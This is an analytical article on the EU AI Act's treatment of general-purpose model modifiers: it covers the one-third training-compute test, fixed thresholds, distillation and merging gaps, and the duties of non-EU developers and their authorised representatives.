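A modifier may use a fixed threshold instead only if it cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it. The Commission gives the example of a developer that has not disclosed the figure to the modifier. If the original model has systemic risk, the fixed threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

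| Original training compute (FLOP) | Class | Threshold if known | Threshold if unknown | Known threshold ÷ unknown threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^23 | Ordinary | 6.7 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 2 |
| 9 × 10^24 | Ordinary | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 90 |
| 2 × 10^25 | Systemic risk | 6.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2 |
| 5 × 10^26 | Systemic risk | 1.7 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 50 |

If a model was trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a modifier that knows this figure can use up to about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP before reaching the threshold. 100,000 H100 chips running at half their peak speed would take roughly 39 days to do that much computation. For a modifier that neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, the threshold is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which 2,000 H100s would reach in the same time at the same speed.

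The fixed thresholds are almost always lower than one-third of a model's actual training compute because they are based on the minimum compute for each class. The exception is a model that the Commission puts in the systemic-risk class despite its low compute. For such a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the real threshold would be 1.7 × 10^24, but a modifier who did not know the training compute could use twice that before reaching the fixed threshold.

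A modifier needs the original model's training compute to apply the one-third test, but the developer decides whether to publish it. The Act requires providers to record their computational resources in the documentation they keep for the authorities. The Commission's description of what integrators must receive covers the model's tasks, architecture, technical requirements and data, but leaves out training compute. Developers of models with systemic risk also report their compute when they notify the Commission, so the AI Office could have the figure, but the modifier has no clear right to see it.

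A company that modifies an open-weight model can at least try to estimate the original model's training compute. It can get the number of weights from the files, but not the number of training tokens. If it concludes that Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro on 15 to 60 trillion tokens, the original compute would be between 9 × 10^24 and 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP, excluding reinforcement learning, and the one-third threshold would be between 3.1 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

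It isn't clear whether a range this wide counts as an estimate. The guidelines require providers to report their own compute to within 30%, but set no accuracy standard for a company estimating the compute behind another company's model. A cautious company would use the bottom of its range. In this example, the bottom is close to the fixed threshold for models with systemic risk, so it would make little difference which one applied.

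#### Choosing between the fixed thresholds

The fixed thresholds are partly circular. A company that modifies a model uses them because it does not know the original compute, but it has to know the model's class to choose between them, and that class depends mainly on compute.

This is not much of a problem for the largest models, because the modifier needs to know only that the total exceeds 10^25 FLOP, but it can be for medium-sized ones. A model with 30 billion active weights crosses 10^25 FLOP after training on about 56 trillion tokens. The Commission's own examples include small models trained on 36 trillion tokens, so a modifier could not rule out 56 trillion from the model's size alone. If it placed the model on the wrong side of 10^25 FLOP, its threshold would be wrong by a factor of 100.

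When the original model's compute is unknown, the threshold depends on whether that model has systemic risk. The 256-chip run, at 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, is about eight times the threshold for an ordinary model, so the modifier becomes a provider. The same run is about one-thirteenth of the threshold for a model with systemic risk, so the modifier takes on no duties. A company that does not know the original compute can therefore train a more powerful and more dangerous model for longer before it takes on duties. That is hard to defend as a policy, although the duties are much heavier once the company exceeds the higher threshold.

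An estimate of a model's compute does not always show whether the model is in the systemic-risk class, because the Commission can add a model for its capabilities or remove one if the developer shows that it does not match the most advanced models. An official list of systemic-risk models would solve most of these problems. Article 52(6) of the Act, reproduced on the website of the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires the Commission to publish one and keep it up to date, subject to protection for trade secrets.

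It is not clear that the Commission has published an official list of models. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), its announcement of the start of enforcement in August, directs companies to the guidelines, the codes of practice and the template for training summaries, but does not mention a list. Until an official list is easy to find, a company that modifies a model has to ask the developer or the AI Office which class the model is in, or work it out for itself. If it cannot determine the class, the safest course is to use the lower threshold of 3.3 × 10^22.

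### The original developer's own training

The one-third test applies only to companies other than the original provider. Under the guidelines, a model starts with its large pre-training run, the initial training on a mass of data that gives it general abilities. Any changes the provider later makes, or has a contractor make, are part of the same model. If Moonshot trained a model with 10^25 FLOP and then used another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, it would still have one model, whereas an unrelated company that did the same reinforcement learning would have a new one.

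Under the Commission's 2025 draft, a provider would have created a new model whenever it spent more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP on modifying one of its own, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the final version dropped this rule and kept a compute threshold only for companies that modify another provider's model.

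The AI Office explains in its FAQ that developers constantly make small changes to models already on the market, and sometimes make much larger ones that they sell under a new name. It found no good way to decide which changes should count, so for legal certainty it treats everything a provider builds on the same pre-training run as one model. A release's name is therefore weak evidence of whether it is legally a new model, and outsiders may need unpublished training details to tell.

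The different treatment makes sense because the original provider already has continuing duties for the model. An unrelated company that modifies the model starts with no such duties, so without a test like this, nobody would have to account for a major change.

The original provider must still add its later training to the total. If it trained a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then adds 3 × 10^24, the total passes 10^25 FLOP and the provider must notify the Commission, even though the model is not new.

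### Fine-tuning through an API

A customer that fine-tunes a model through an API supplies the training examples but may never hold the weights, so it is not obvious whether the customer or the company running the model has modified it.

According to footnote 12 of the guidelines, whether the original provider or the downstream company modifies the model depends on the circumstances, and who controls the weights may be an important factor. If a customer fine-tunes one of OpenAI's closed models through OpenAI's API, and OpenAI keeps the weights, this factor suggests that OpenAI is the one modifying the model. The change would then be part of the existing model's lifecycle, and the customer would not become a provider, however much compute it paid for.

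But control of the weights is only one factor. The AI Office also considers who had authority over the training, as it does with commissioned models. A customer that designs a huge training run, supplies all the data and has exclusive use of the result has a good deal of authority over the training, even if the weights stay on OpenAI's servers.

The footnote is harder to apply when an independent host offers the fine-tuning. Suppose a bank has Fireworks fine-tune Kimi K3. Moonshot has no control over this copy of the weights and takes no part in the training, so the modifier is either the bank or Fireworks. If the bank chooses the data, sets the goal and can download the result, it is probably the modifier, and Fireworks is its contractor. Fireworks is probably the modifier if it designs the modification itself and sells the resulting model to many customers.

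Hardly any customer would exceed the threshold in this way today. If K3 has as many active weights as K3.1 Pro, training it on a billion tokens would take about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a fiftieth of the lowest fixed threshold. A host that does this for a thousand customers should not have to add the runs together, because each customer receives a separate version of the model.

### Several modifications in a row

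The guidelines don't address models that several companies modify in turn. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP. Company B adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes the result, and company C then adds another 3 × 10^24. Each has used 30% as much compute as the developer, so neither is a provider under the one-third test. Yet together they have added 60%, and C's model could differ from the original far more than one modified by a single company using 34%, which would be a provider.

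C would be no worse off if it treated B's version as the original, because the threshold would then be about 4.3 × 10^24, a third of the 1.3 × 10^25 total compute used to train that version. The AI Office could still apply the underlying standard and find that C's model had changed significantly, but it would have to decide whether to hold C responsible for changes that B made.

The case is easier to judge when one company modifies a model in several rounds. If B used 20% in March and another 20% in June, it should count 40%. Otherwise, any company could avoid the test by splitting its training into smaller runs.

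Some companies merge models by averaging their weights, which can produce an even larger change with almost no training. If two models took 6 × 10^24 FLOP each, the annex adds these together, so the merged model has a cumulative count of 1.2 × 10^25 and would be in the systemic-risk class. But averaging takes very little compute, so unless the company also counts the second model's training as part of its modification, it stays well below the one-third threshold, and the merged model has no provider to assess its risks. The guidelines do not address this conflict.

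### What a new provider owes

For an ordinary model, a modifier that becomes a provider has duties only for what it changed. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP and trains it on medical text with another 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The company must document the added training, for instance by supplementing the original developer's documentation, and give integrators the corresponding information about it. Its copyright policy and public summary need to cover only the medical text. The rules on authorised representatives and the open-source exemption apply to it as to any other provider.

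The company owes these duties only if it also meets the rest of the definition of a provider, which includes placing the modified model on the market. Some purely internal uses do not count as placing it on the market.

The burden is far heavier if the original model has systemic risk. The Commission presumes that the modified model has it too, so the modifier takes on all the duties that apply to such models. The guidelines limit the documentation and copyright duties to the modification, but not the safety duties. Limiting the safety duties would be difficult, since a tester cannot examine a model's new abilities separately from the old ones they build on.

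The modifier must also notify the Commission within the usual two weeks. A company that plans to use 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a model trained with 10^25 FLOP knows in advance that it will reach 50% of the original compute, which is above the one-third threshold, so it may have to notify the Commission before training begins. The notification must give the compute to two significant figures and explain how the company estimated it.

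Like any other provider in this class, the company can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones. A company that has shrunk and specialised a frontier model might succeed. But it must provide the evidence and can't rely on filters or other safeguards, because the Commission treats these as ways to manage a risk, not as proof that there is none.

A modifier can take on these duties even if the original model was not in the systemic-risk class. Suppose the original took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and the modifier adds 3 × 10^24. The addition is 37.5% of the original compute, which is more than one-third, so the modifier is a provider. The original training also counts toward the modified model's cumulative compute, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and puts the model in the systemic-risk class.

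If the modifier added only 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the total would still be 1.05 × 10^25, but the added compute would be 31% of the original model's. The model would then exceed the systemic-risk threshold, although no company had done enough to become its provider under the one-third test. The AI Office could argue that moving a model into the highest class is a significant change in systemic risk, which the legal standard covers whatever the modifier's share. That seems the better reading, but a modifier that relied on the one-third test alone would conclude that it was not the provider.

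In a borderline case like this, the AI Office is more likely to start with a discussion than a fine. According to the FAQ, as summarized in CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the office has relied mainly on technical talks with companies and expects to use its formal powers when such talks are not enough. A modifier will be much better placed in those talks if it has already recorded its estimates and the reasons for them.

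## Whether compute share is a sound measure of a changed model

A modification that uses a large share of the original compute has probably changed the model a good deal, but a small share is poor evidence that little has changed. The Chinese lab DeepSeek took one of its own models from weak to strong at competition mathematics using about 4% of the computing time it had spent on the original. Another company that modified the model this way would stay far below the one-third threshold at which the Commission normally treats a modifier as a provider.

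The European Commission's case for the one-third test comes down to four claims:

1. A modification that uses more than a third of the original compute changes the model significantly.
2. A smaller modification usually does not.
3. The original developer can foresee how small modifications will affect the model's risks, but not how large ones will.
4. Companies can estimate compute easily enough to know whether they exceed the threshold.

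The Commission only implies the claims about smaller modifications, but without them it would have little reason to exempt the companies that make them.

### Large modifications

More training generally changes a model more, but the method also matters. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research service, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) examined whether compute, cost or the amount of data can predict how much a model's behaviour will change. They concluded that only experiments can establish such a link, because some methods change a model more than others with the same compute. Low-rank adaptation, for example, trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original weights unchanged, which takes less compute than retraining the whole model.

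A company could therefore exceed the threshold without changing the model much, for instance by training for months on text similar to what the model had already seen. This kind of error does little harm, because few companies would pay for such a run, and one that did could tell the AI Office that its model had hardly changed. If the original was an ordinary general-purpose model, the company would only have to document its own additions.

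*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a recent example of a large modification. The developers continued a model's pre-training, mostly in one phase of 974 billion tokens, and then fine-tuned it. The released version took about 53,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips. At 40% of the chips' peak speed, that is roughly 7.6 × 10^22 FLOP. This exceeds a third of the original model's compute only if the original took less than about 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and many models with a few billion weights take more.

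### Small modifications with large effects

DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, shows how much a small modification can do. DeepSeek built it from its V3 model, which took 2,788,000 GPU hours to train on Nvidia's H800 chips, according to Willison, in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company first made an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding the model for correct final answers and for using the required format. The model's average score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

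Training R1-Zero used 512 chips for 198 hours, or about 101,000 chip-hours, which is 3.6% of V3's total. The finished R1 needed another 80 hours on the same number of chips and about 5,000 chip-hours to prepare training data, for a total of 147,000 chip-hours, or 5.3%. The share is similar when measured by cost. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts R1 at $294,000 and its base model at about $6 million. To reach a third of V3's computing time, DeepSeek would have had to use more than six times as many chip-hours on R1 as it did.

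The example is only an illustration, because DeepSeek made both models and the one-third test applies only to companies that modify another company's model. Chip-hours are also an imperfect substitute for FLOP. Reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text, which uses chips less efficiently than training does, so R1's true share was probably below 5%. R1-Zero became much better at problems with checkable answers but remained limited at writing and general questions, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one reply. Under the Commission's standard, however, a significant change in capabilities is enough to make the modifier a provider, even if the model's range of tasks stays the same.

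R1 is not an isolated case. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research that compared ways of improving a finished model with training it for longer. Most of the techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Some of the other techniques, such as better prompts, do not change the weights.

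Compute is an even worse guide to the loss of safety features. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that removing skills or knowledge from a model is much easier than adding them. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and Williams and colleagues report that others can undo this training cheaply while keeping most of the model's abilities. A company can also undo it by accident when fine-tuning a model on harmless data. Hacker and Holweg add in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that very little fine-tuning can make a model behave badly in unexpected ways. They conclude that a small dataset does not prove that a modification is minor.

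Reinforcement learning could bring more modifications above the threshold. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that training after pre-training may have used 40% of the total compute for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. If so, it used two-thirds as much compute as pre-training, and an outside company that did the same work on the same base would have used twice the threshold. Smaller projects are still far below it. *Glasseek* (2026) describes training Qwen3.5-9B, a small Alibaba model, to carry out long searches, which took about 1,776 chip-hours, 86% of them for reinforcement learning. On H100 chips at 40% of peak speed, that would be about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, a thirteenth of the lowest fixed threshold.

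### What the original developer can foresee

A developer that cannot foresee the effects of modifications above the threshold may not be able to foresee those of smaller ones either. Pacchiardi and colleagues knew of no technique for calculating in advance the most that a given amount of fine-tuning could change a developer's model. They doubted that anyone would develop one soon, because the result depends on data the developer has not seen.

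But developers can foresee some kinds of modification. Anyone who publishes a model's weights should expect somebody to remove its refusals. Teichmann thinks developers can foresee others adapting their models for hazardous purposes. According to Williams and colleagues, many developers already leave a safety margin when they assess a model's abilities, and some test modifications themselves to see whether they increase the risk. A developer that had tried reinforcement learning on its own model would have had some warning of an improvement like R1's.

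So what a developer can foresee depends more on the kind of modification than on its compute. Removing refusals takes little compute and has predictable effects, but a narrow fine-tuning run can take just as little and have effects that nobody expects. A developer that has published its weights cannot prevent either.

### How easily companies can check compute

Compute has practical advantages as a measure. It combines model size and the amount of training data in a single number, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that developers can know it early and outsiders can verify it. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, also prefers compute to data volume, because data quality matters more. Developers must track their compute anyway to work out their energy use.

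The developers of the Indic model recorded their computation in enough detail to show the eight chip-hours they spent compressing the model, but they left out the computation used for tests, discarded runs and translating training text. The Commission would not count tests or failed experiments either. For a model with systemic risk, however, it would count the translation if the translated text was private, so even a careful engineering record can give the wrong legal total.

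A JRC study, *Training compute thresholds*, discusses how hard it is to estimate compute for complex architectures and calls for standard methods. For a modifier, the larger problem is usually that the developer has not published how much compute it used to train the original model.

Even an exact compute figure would not be enough to determine how dangerous a model is. In a 2025 paper for the think tank CERRE, Meyers and colleagues question whether training compute is a sufficient, or even a necessary, criterion for estimating risk.

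### Three gaps in the test

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine several loopholes in laws that rely on training compute, including fine-tuning, reusing existing models and expanding a small model into a larger one. The EU's test has three such gaps.

#### Several companies in a row

When several companies modify a model in turn, each can stay below the threshold while the combined change keeps growing. If eight companies each added just under a third of all the compute spent before their turn, the total would reach almost ten times the original.

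Measuring behaviour would at least show the combined effect of successive modifications. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest scoring a model on several broad abilities before and after a modification, then adding up the differences. If one company raises a model's mathematics score from 60 to 70 and the next raises its law score from 50 to 62, the final model is 22 points from the original. This total is accurate as long as later changes do not reverse earlier ones.

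It is still unclear who should document the model. The last company to modify it knows what it added but may know little about the earlier changes. Hacker and Holweg propose a register of modified models that later companies and the AI Office could consult, but registration would be voluntary, so a company with something to hide could choose not to register.

#### A model just below 10^25 FLOP

A small modification can take an ordinary model over the systemic-risk threshold without making the modifier a provider. In an extreme case, a developer trains a model with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company modifies it with another 2 × 10^23, or about 2% more. Neither company then clearly owes the safety duties.

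According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission's April 2025 draft included a presumption that a company modifying an ordinary model became the provider of a systemic-risk model if the combined compute passed 10^25 FLOP. The final rules on modifiers omit this presumption. Hacker and Holweg supported the idea because it would stop companies from avoiding the safety duties by dividing a model's development among themselves.

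But the draft rule would have been harsh in this example, because the second company would have taken on every safety duty for a model almost identical to one whose developer had none. And when a company has added only 2% more compute, crossing the threshold is not good evidence that systemic risk has changed significantly.

Models that fall just under the 10^25 FLOP line may be rarer than they seem, because a developer checking its model against that line must also count the compute it used to generate private training data. If updating the weights alone took 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the compute for generating data could easily put the original model over the line, and its developer would then owe the safety duties from the start.

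#### A small model that imitates a large one

Distillation can give a small model much of a large one's ability, but the Commission does not count the compute that trained the large model. Updating a distilled model's weights can take as little as 6 × 10^22 FLOP, below the 10^23 FLOP that normally marks a general-purpose model. The new model could still count as general-purpose if it were unusually versatile for its compute.

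Hacker and Holweg would treat a distilled model as new and the company that made it as its provider. They would also presume that a model distilled from one above a compute threshold has inherited its capabilities, unless evidence shows otherwise. This presumption seems right for a close imitation of a frontier model, but most small models copy only some of what the large one can do, and the companies that make them would have to run expensive tests to prove it. The Commission can already be more selective by designating a model as having systemic risk because of its capabilities.

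The law works even less well when a company distils a large model into an existing small one, which makes the company a modifier of the small model. Suppose the small model has 10 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The one-third threshold is then 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Training the small model on a billion tokens written by the large model takes 6 × 10^19 FLOP, one five-thousandth of the threshold. DeepSeek used distillation to give smaller models some of R1's reasoning ability, and reports that they outperformed the ordinary instruction-trained versions of the same models.

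### Who answers for a modified model below the threshold

Orrick's lawyers point out that neither the Act nor the guidelines identify who must make sure a modified model complies when the modifier does not become its provider. In their view, the guidelines imply that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes it did not make.

For open-weight models this would be nearly impossible. Williams and colleagues cite a count of more than 900,000 models on Hugging Face, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Moonshot cannot document a version of Kimi K3 it has never heard of, and the Act does not require modifiers to tell it. Hacker and Holweg also think it makes no sense to put these duties on the original provider, which often does not know about the fine-tuning.

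A narrower reading, under which the original provider answers only for its own model, is more workable. If that model has systemic risk, the provider's assessment must account for foreseeable modifications. But nobody then owes a provider's duties for the fine-tuned version. Orrick warns that this could defeat the Act's transparency aim, since new training data can give a model different biases and risks that nobody documents.

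Releasing a modified model under a new name may affect whether the company counts as its provider. Orrick, relying on the Blue Guide, suggests that a company becomes the provider if it puts a modified model on the market under its own name or trademark. Hacker and Holweg draw a similar conclusion by analogy with the rule on rebranding high-risk systems, though they would not apply it to a made-up name, such as "UnicornGPT", that does not suggest the company developed the model. A court might reject the analogy, but it is more persuasive for a company that modifies a model than for a host that only renames one, because the modifier has done some of the development.

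#### What the original provider can do

A provider that licenses its model commercially can protect itself by contract. Orrick recommends requiring customers to report their modifications promptly, supply the necessary documentation, allow audits and pay for updating the provider's own disclosures. The contract can also forbid certain kinds of fine-tuning and make the customer cover any fine that its changes cause. If the provider runs the model itself, it can monitor customers' fine-tuning and limit how much they do.

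These terms are harder to combine with an open-source release, because a provider can lose its exemption by limiting modification. Moonshot probably has no exemption for K3.1 Pro, so it could require everyone who fine-tunes the model to report it, but it would have trouble finding those who didn't.

The provider should also keep an unmodified copy of the model. Hacker and Holweg recommend running the same tests on the original and the modified version. If only the modified version produces a harmful answer, the modification is probably the cause.

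This evidence could matter most in a lawsuit. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 2026, covers software and treats a company that substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer. It covers only certain harms, mainly death, injury and damage to consumers' property or data. Hacker and Holweg want the same modifications to count as substantial under both the directive and the AI Act. But the Commission's guidelines do not apply to liability, so a court need not adopt the one-third test. A company that used 5% of the original compute could have no duties as a provider under the AI Act and still have to compensate someone its model injured.

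### Other ways to decide when a modifier has duties

Williams and colleagues would base regulation on risk. They would regulate a modifier only if the original model was already regulated and the modifier either knowingly weakened its safeguards or had other reason to think the risk might be unacceptable. Such reasons could include a warning from the developer, much better performance in a dangerous field, or heavy use of compute. The modifier would have to register, then show either that it had not raised the risk too far or that it had brought the risk back under control.

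Their proposal would cover modifications that remove a model's refusals, however little compute they took. But each company would have to judge its own risk, and a small firm may not know how. The authority would also have many more companies to supervise. Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 customer organisations to 18,000 during 2023. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend starting with voluntary guidance and duties on the original developers, and regulating modifiers directly only if evidence of harm builds up. They found surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm from modified models, which lends some support to the Commission's caution.

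Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third test and add a short risk review, which they call consequence scanning, in which the company considers who might be harmed and how. If the review found a major risk, the company would be a provider even if its compute share were below the threshold. Each company along the chain would then test and document its own part, and small firms could use templates.

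They would set quite a low threshold for becoming a provider. In one of their examples, a company fine-tunes a model on news reports, and the model then falsely accuses someone of a crime. They would treat the company as a provider because the review should have revealed the danger. By that reasoning, a newspaper that fine-tuned a model on its own archive could become a provider too. The company also conducts the review itself and has a strong incentive to find that the risk is small.

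Pacchiardi and colleagues would measure the change in behaviour directly. They prefer comparing scores for broad abilities to comparing individual answers, because general-purpose models have so many uses that comparing answers would require an enormous set of tests. The regulator would still have to choose how large a difference makes a new model. Ability scores may also fail to show that a model no longer refuses dangerous requests, because its abilities may not have changed. The researchers suggest adding scores for a model's tendencies, but leave the details to future work.

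The table applies each approach to four modifications of a regulated model.

| Modification | One-third test | Risk test (Williams) | Compute plus risk review (Hacker and Holweg) | Ability scores (Pacchiardi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another company repeats the R1 training, with 5% of the compute | No duties | Duties if it has reason to suspect an unacceptable risk | Probably duties | Probably a new model |
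| A company removes the refusals, with almost no compute | No duties | Duties | Duties | Not a new model |
| A newspaper fine-tunes the model on its archive | No duties | Probably no duties | Probably duties | Probably not a new model |
| A company trains on familiar text, with 40% of the compute and little effect | Probably duties | Possibly duties | Duties unless it proves the effect was small | Not a new model |

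A fixed amount of compute, which California's vetoed bill SB 1047 used for fine-tuning, would not solve the problem in the second row either.

### The Commission's reply

The Commission concedes much of this criticism in the guidelines. It calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and says it will keep looking for other criteria that small companies could apply easily. It also expects to learn from enforcement and court rulings, and may amend or withdraw the guidelines. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), the full record of the JRC's compute study, also proposes regular reviews of compute thresholds.

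The Commission also softened the test before adopting it. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the final version replaced the draft's presumptions with criteria that are only indicative. The AI Office could therefore still find that an outside company had become a provider if it achieved an improvement like R1's with 5% of the original compute.

This answers the criticism that the Commission has confused compute with change, but it weakens the main argument for using compute. Companies want a numerical threshold so they can tell before training whether they will count as providers. If the AI Office often treated companies below the threshold as providers, companies could no longer rely on it. If it never did, the underlying standard would have no effect on modifications that use little compute.

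Lowering the threshold, say to 5% of the original compute, would impose manageable costs on companies that modify ordinary models, since their duties cover only what they added. But a company that modified a model with systemic risk would take on the safety duties for the whole model. A lower threshold would therefore work better for the documentation duties than for the safety duties. For the safety duties, a test for weakened safeguards would identify dangerous modifications more accurately.

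## When the developer is outside the EU

Responsibility for a foreign model does not normally pass to a company inside the EU. If Moonshot neglects its duties for K3, those duties do not pass to a cloud company with an office in Frankfurt or to a German company that builds K3 into a product.

The Commission makes one exception, for developers that have clearly excluded the EU. The company that builds the model into a product and brings it to the EU then becomes the provider, although it may know almost nothing about how the developer trained the model.

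### The foreign developer and its representative

Article 2 of the AI Act, as reproduced by AGORA, covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established. The developer doesn't have to sell anything in the EU itself. Suppose a Chinese lab supplies its model only to a company in Singapore, which builds it into a translation app and sells the app in Spain. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the model reaches the EU market along with the app, and the lab is the model's provider.

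A provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU, by written mandate, before its model reaches the EU market. Article 54, in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the Act, lists the tasks the mandate must cover. The representative must check that the provider has written its technical documentation and met its other duties, including the safety duties if the model has systemic risk. It must keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market. It must also answer reasoned requests from the AI Office and cooperate in any action the authorities take over the model. The AI Office can write to the representative as well as, or instead of, the provider.

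The representative can be a subsidiary or an outside firm. Stephenson Harwood's *The Role of the Authorised Representative under the EU AI Act* (2024) recommends a separate services contract alongside the mandate, which would limit liability and require one side to cover certain losses of the other. A company takes on the role only by accepting the mandate, so Amazon doesn't become Moonshot's representative by selling K3.

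A representative has to check the provider's work but doesn't have to do it. For example, if a lab has published no summary of its training data, its representative need not write one. But if the representative has reason to think that the lab is breaking the rules, it must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why. Article 54 makes no exception for small breaches. Read literally, it would require a representative to resign over one late update to the documentation. In practice, a sensible representative would first ask the lab to fix the problem.

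When a representative must resign over a breach, the AI Office is warned but loses its contact in the EU. Suppose a representative in Dublin resigns after discovering that a Chinese lab has never tested its systemic-risk model. The AI Office can still ask the former representative for an explanation, but it has to pursue the lab itself in China, and the lab no longer has a representative.

A model's representative probably faces no fine under the Act, including from the Commission, though a client could still sue it for breach of contract. Friedl (2025) writes that representatives can themselves be fined under Article 99, but the part he cites refers to the duties in Article 22, which apply to representatives for high-risk AI systems. A model's representative has its duties under Article 54, and the separate article on fines for general-purpose models mentions only providers.

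A lab that qualifies for the open-source exemption needs no EU representative, so nobody in the EU has to answer questions about its copyright policy or training summary. The developer of K3.1 Pro very probably needs one whatever the model's licence, because the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

A lab that lacks a required representative is still the provider. The European Commission can ask it to appoint one, restrict the model's availability if it refuses, and fine it. A European customer whose supplier has no representative may find it harder to get the documentation it is entitled to. The customer can complain through a channel that the Commission opened in August 2026 for companies that build AI systems on other companies' models.

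### When the developer has excluded the EU

To avoid becoming the provider in a case like the Singapore app, a developer must have excluded distribution and use of the model in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", under paragraphs 58 and 59 of the guidelines. The exclusion must cover both the model and products that contain it. If an integrator brings such a product to the EU anyway, the integrator becomes the model's provider.

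Without this exception, a lab that did not want to enter the EU market could acquire duties there because a customer sold a product in the EU. The exception places the duties on the company that chose to enter the market, even if that company is also outside the EU. If the Singapore company sold its translation app in Spain against the lab's terms, it would be the provider and would have to appoint its own representative.

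Meta's terms for Llama 4, an open-weight model from April 2025, probably do not meet the Commission's standard, because they exclude some developers but leave the EU market open to others. They give no licence to people living in the EU or to companies with their main place of business there, but they let people in the EU use products that contain the model. The terms therefore allow a company in Chicago to build Llama 4 into an accounting program and sell it in Italy.

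A company in Milan that built the same program would breach Meta's terms, but that would be a matter between the company and Meta and would not make the company the provider of Llama 4. Paragraph 59 depends on whether the developer has excluded use in the EU, and Meta has not. If the Chicago company's program is already on sale in Italy, Llama 4 is also already on the EU market, with Meta as its provider.

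Tencent, the Chinese internet company, has gone much further. Its community licence for several of its Hunyuan models forbids using or distributing them outside a defined territory, which excludes the EU and, in some versions, the United Kingdom and South Korea. If the Chicago company put one of these models into its accounting program and sold it in Italy, Tencent would have a strong argument that the Chicago company was the provider.

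The table shows how the exception applies to these licences and to some harder cases. In each case, an integrator sells a product in the EU that contains the model.

| What the developer has done | Has it clearly excluded the EU? | Likely provider |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed the model worldwide | No | Developer |
| Required large hosts to sign a separate agreement, as Moonshot does for K3 | No | Developer |
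| Refused a licence to EU companies but allowed products for EU users, as Meta does for Llama 4 | No | Developer |
| Forbidden all use and distribution in the EU, as Tencent does for some Hunyuan models | Yes | Integrator |
| Forbidden all use in the EU but sold its own app there with the same model | No | Developer |
| Written only that it "does not recommend" use in the EU | Probably not | Developer |

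A lab also can't escape its duties by changing the licence later. Suppose it releases a model worldwide in July and adds an EU exclusion in October. The lab is still the model's provider because the model has already reached the EU market. The same is probably true if the exclusion appears only in the licence for an improved version, because the Commission treats further training by the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle.

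The exception is harder to apply to open weights, because anyone in Europe can usually download them whatever the licence allows. The Blue Guide suggests that Tencent did not place its model on the EU market by uploading the files to a public site, though one could argue that it did. The Guide treats an online offer as made in the EU only if the seller targets customers there, and a licence that forbids them to use the product is good evidence that the seller does not.

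The harder objection is that a developer could exclude the EU in its licence and never enforce the exclusion, gaining users and reputation in Europe while a small integrator carried the legal duties. The guidelines do not require a developer to block downloads from EU addresses or pursue companies that ignore the licence. But if the developer knowingly helped European customers, for instance by answering their support requests, the AI Office could reasonably find that the exclusion was not unequivocal.

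### A host that sells access to an excluded model

Paragraph 59 makes a company the provider only if it integrates the excluded model into an AI system. A host that sells only API access to the model does not supply an AI system, so this exception does not make it the provider.

Suppose a US host sells a company in Munich API access to one of Tencent's Hunyuan models, knowing that the licence excludes the EU. Because of that exclusion, Tencent has a good argument that it is not the provider. The host did not develop the model, so it does not fit the Act's definition of a provider either. If the Munich company builds the model into a customer-service product, it becomes the provider and takes on the duties.

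If the host adds a chat page where people in the EU can try the model, the host probably becomes an integrator and, under paragraph 59, the provider. Adding a fairly simple web page would therefore take the host from owing none of a provider's duties to owing all of them.

The AI Office could try to close this gap by treating the host like an integrator. The Commission wants every model used in the EU to comply, including models that customers use through an API. It would be odd to hold the customer responsible but excuse the host that made the model available.

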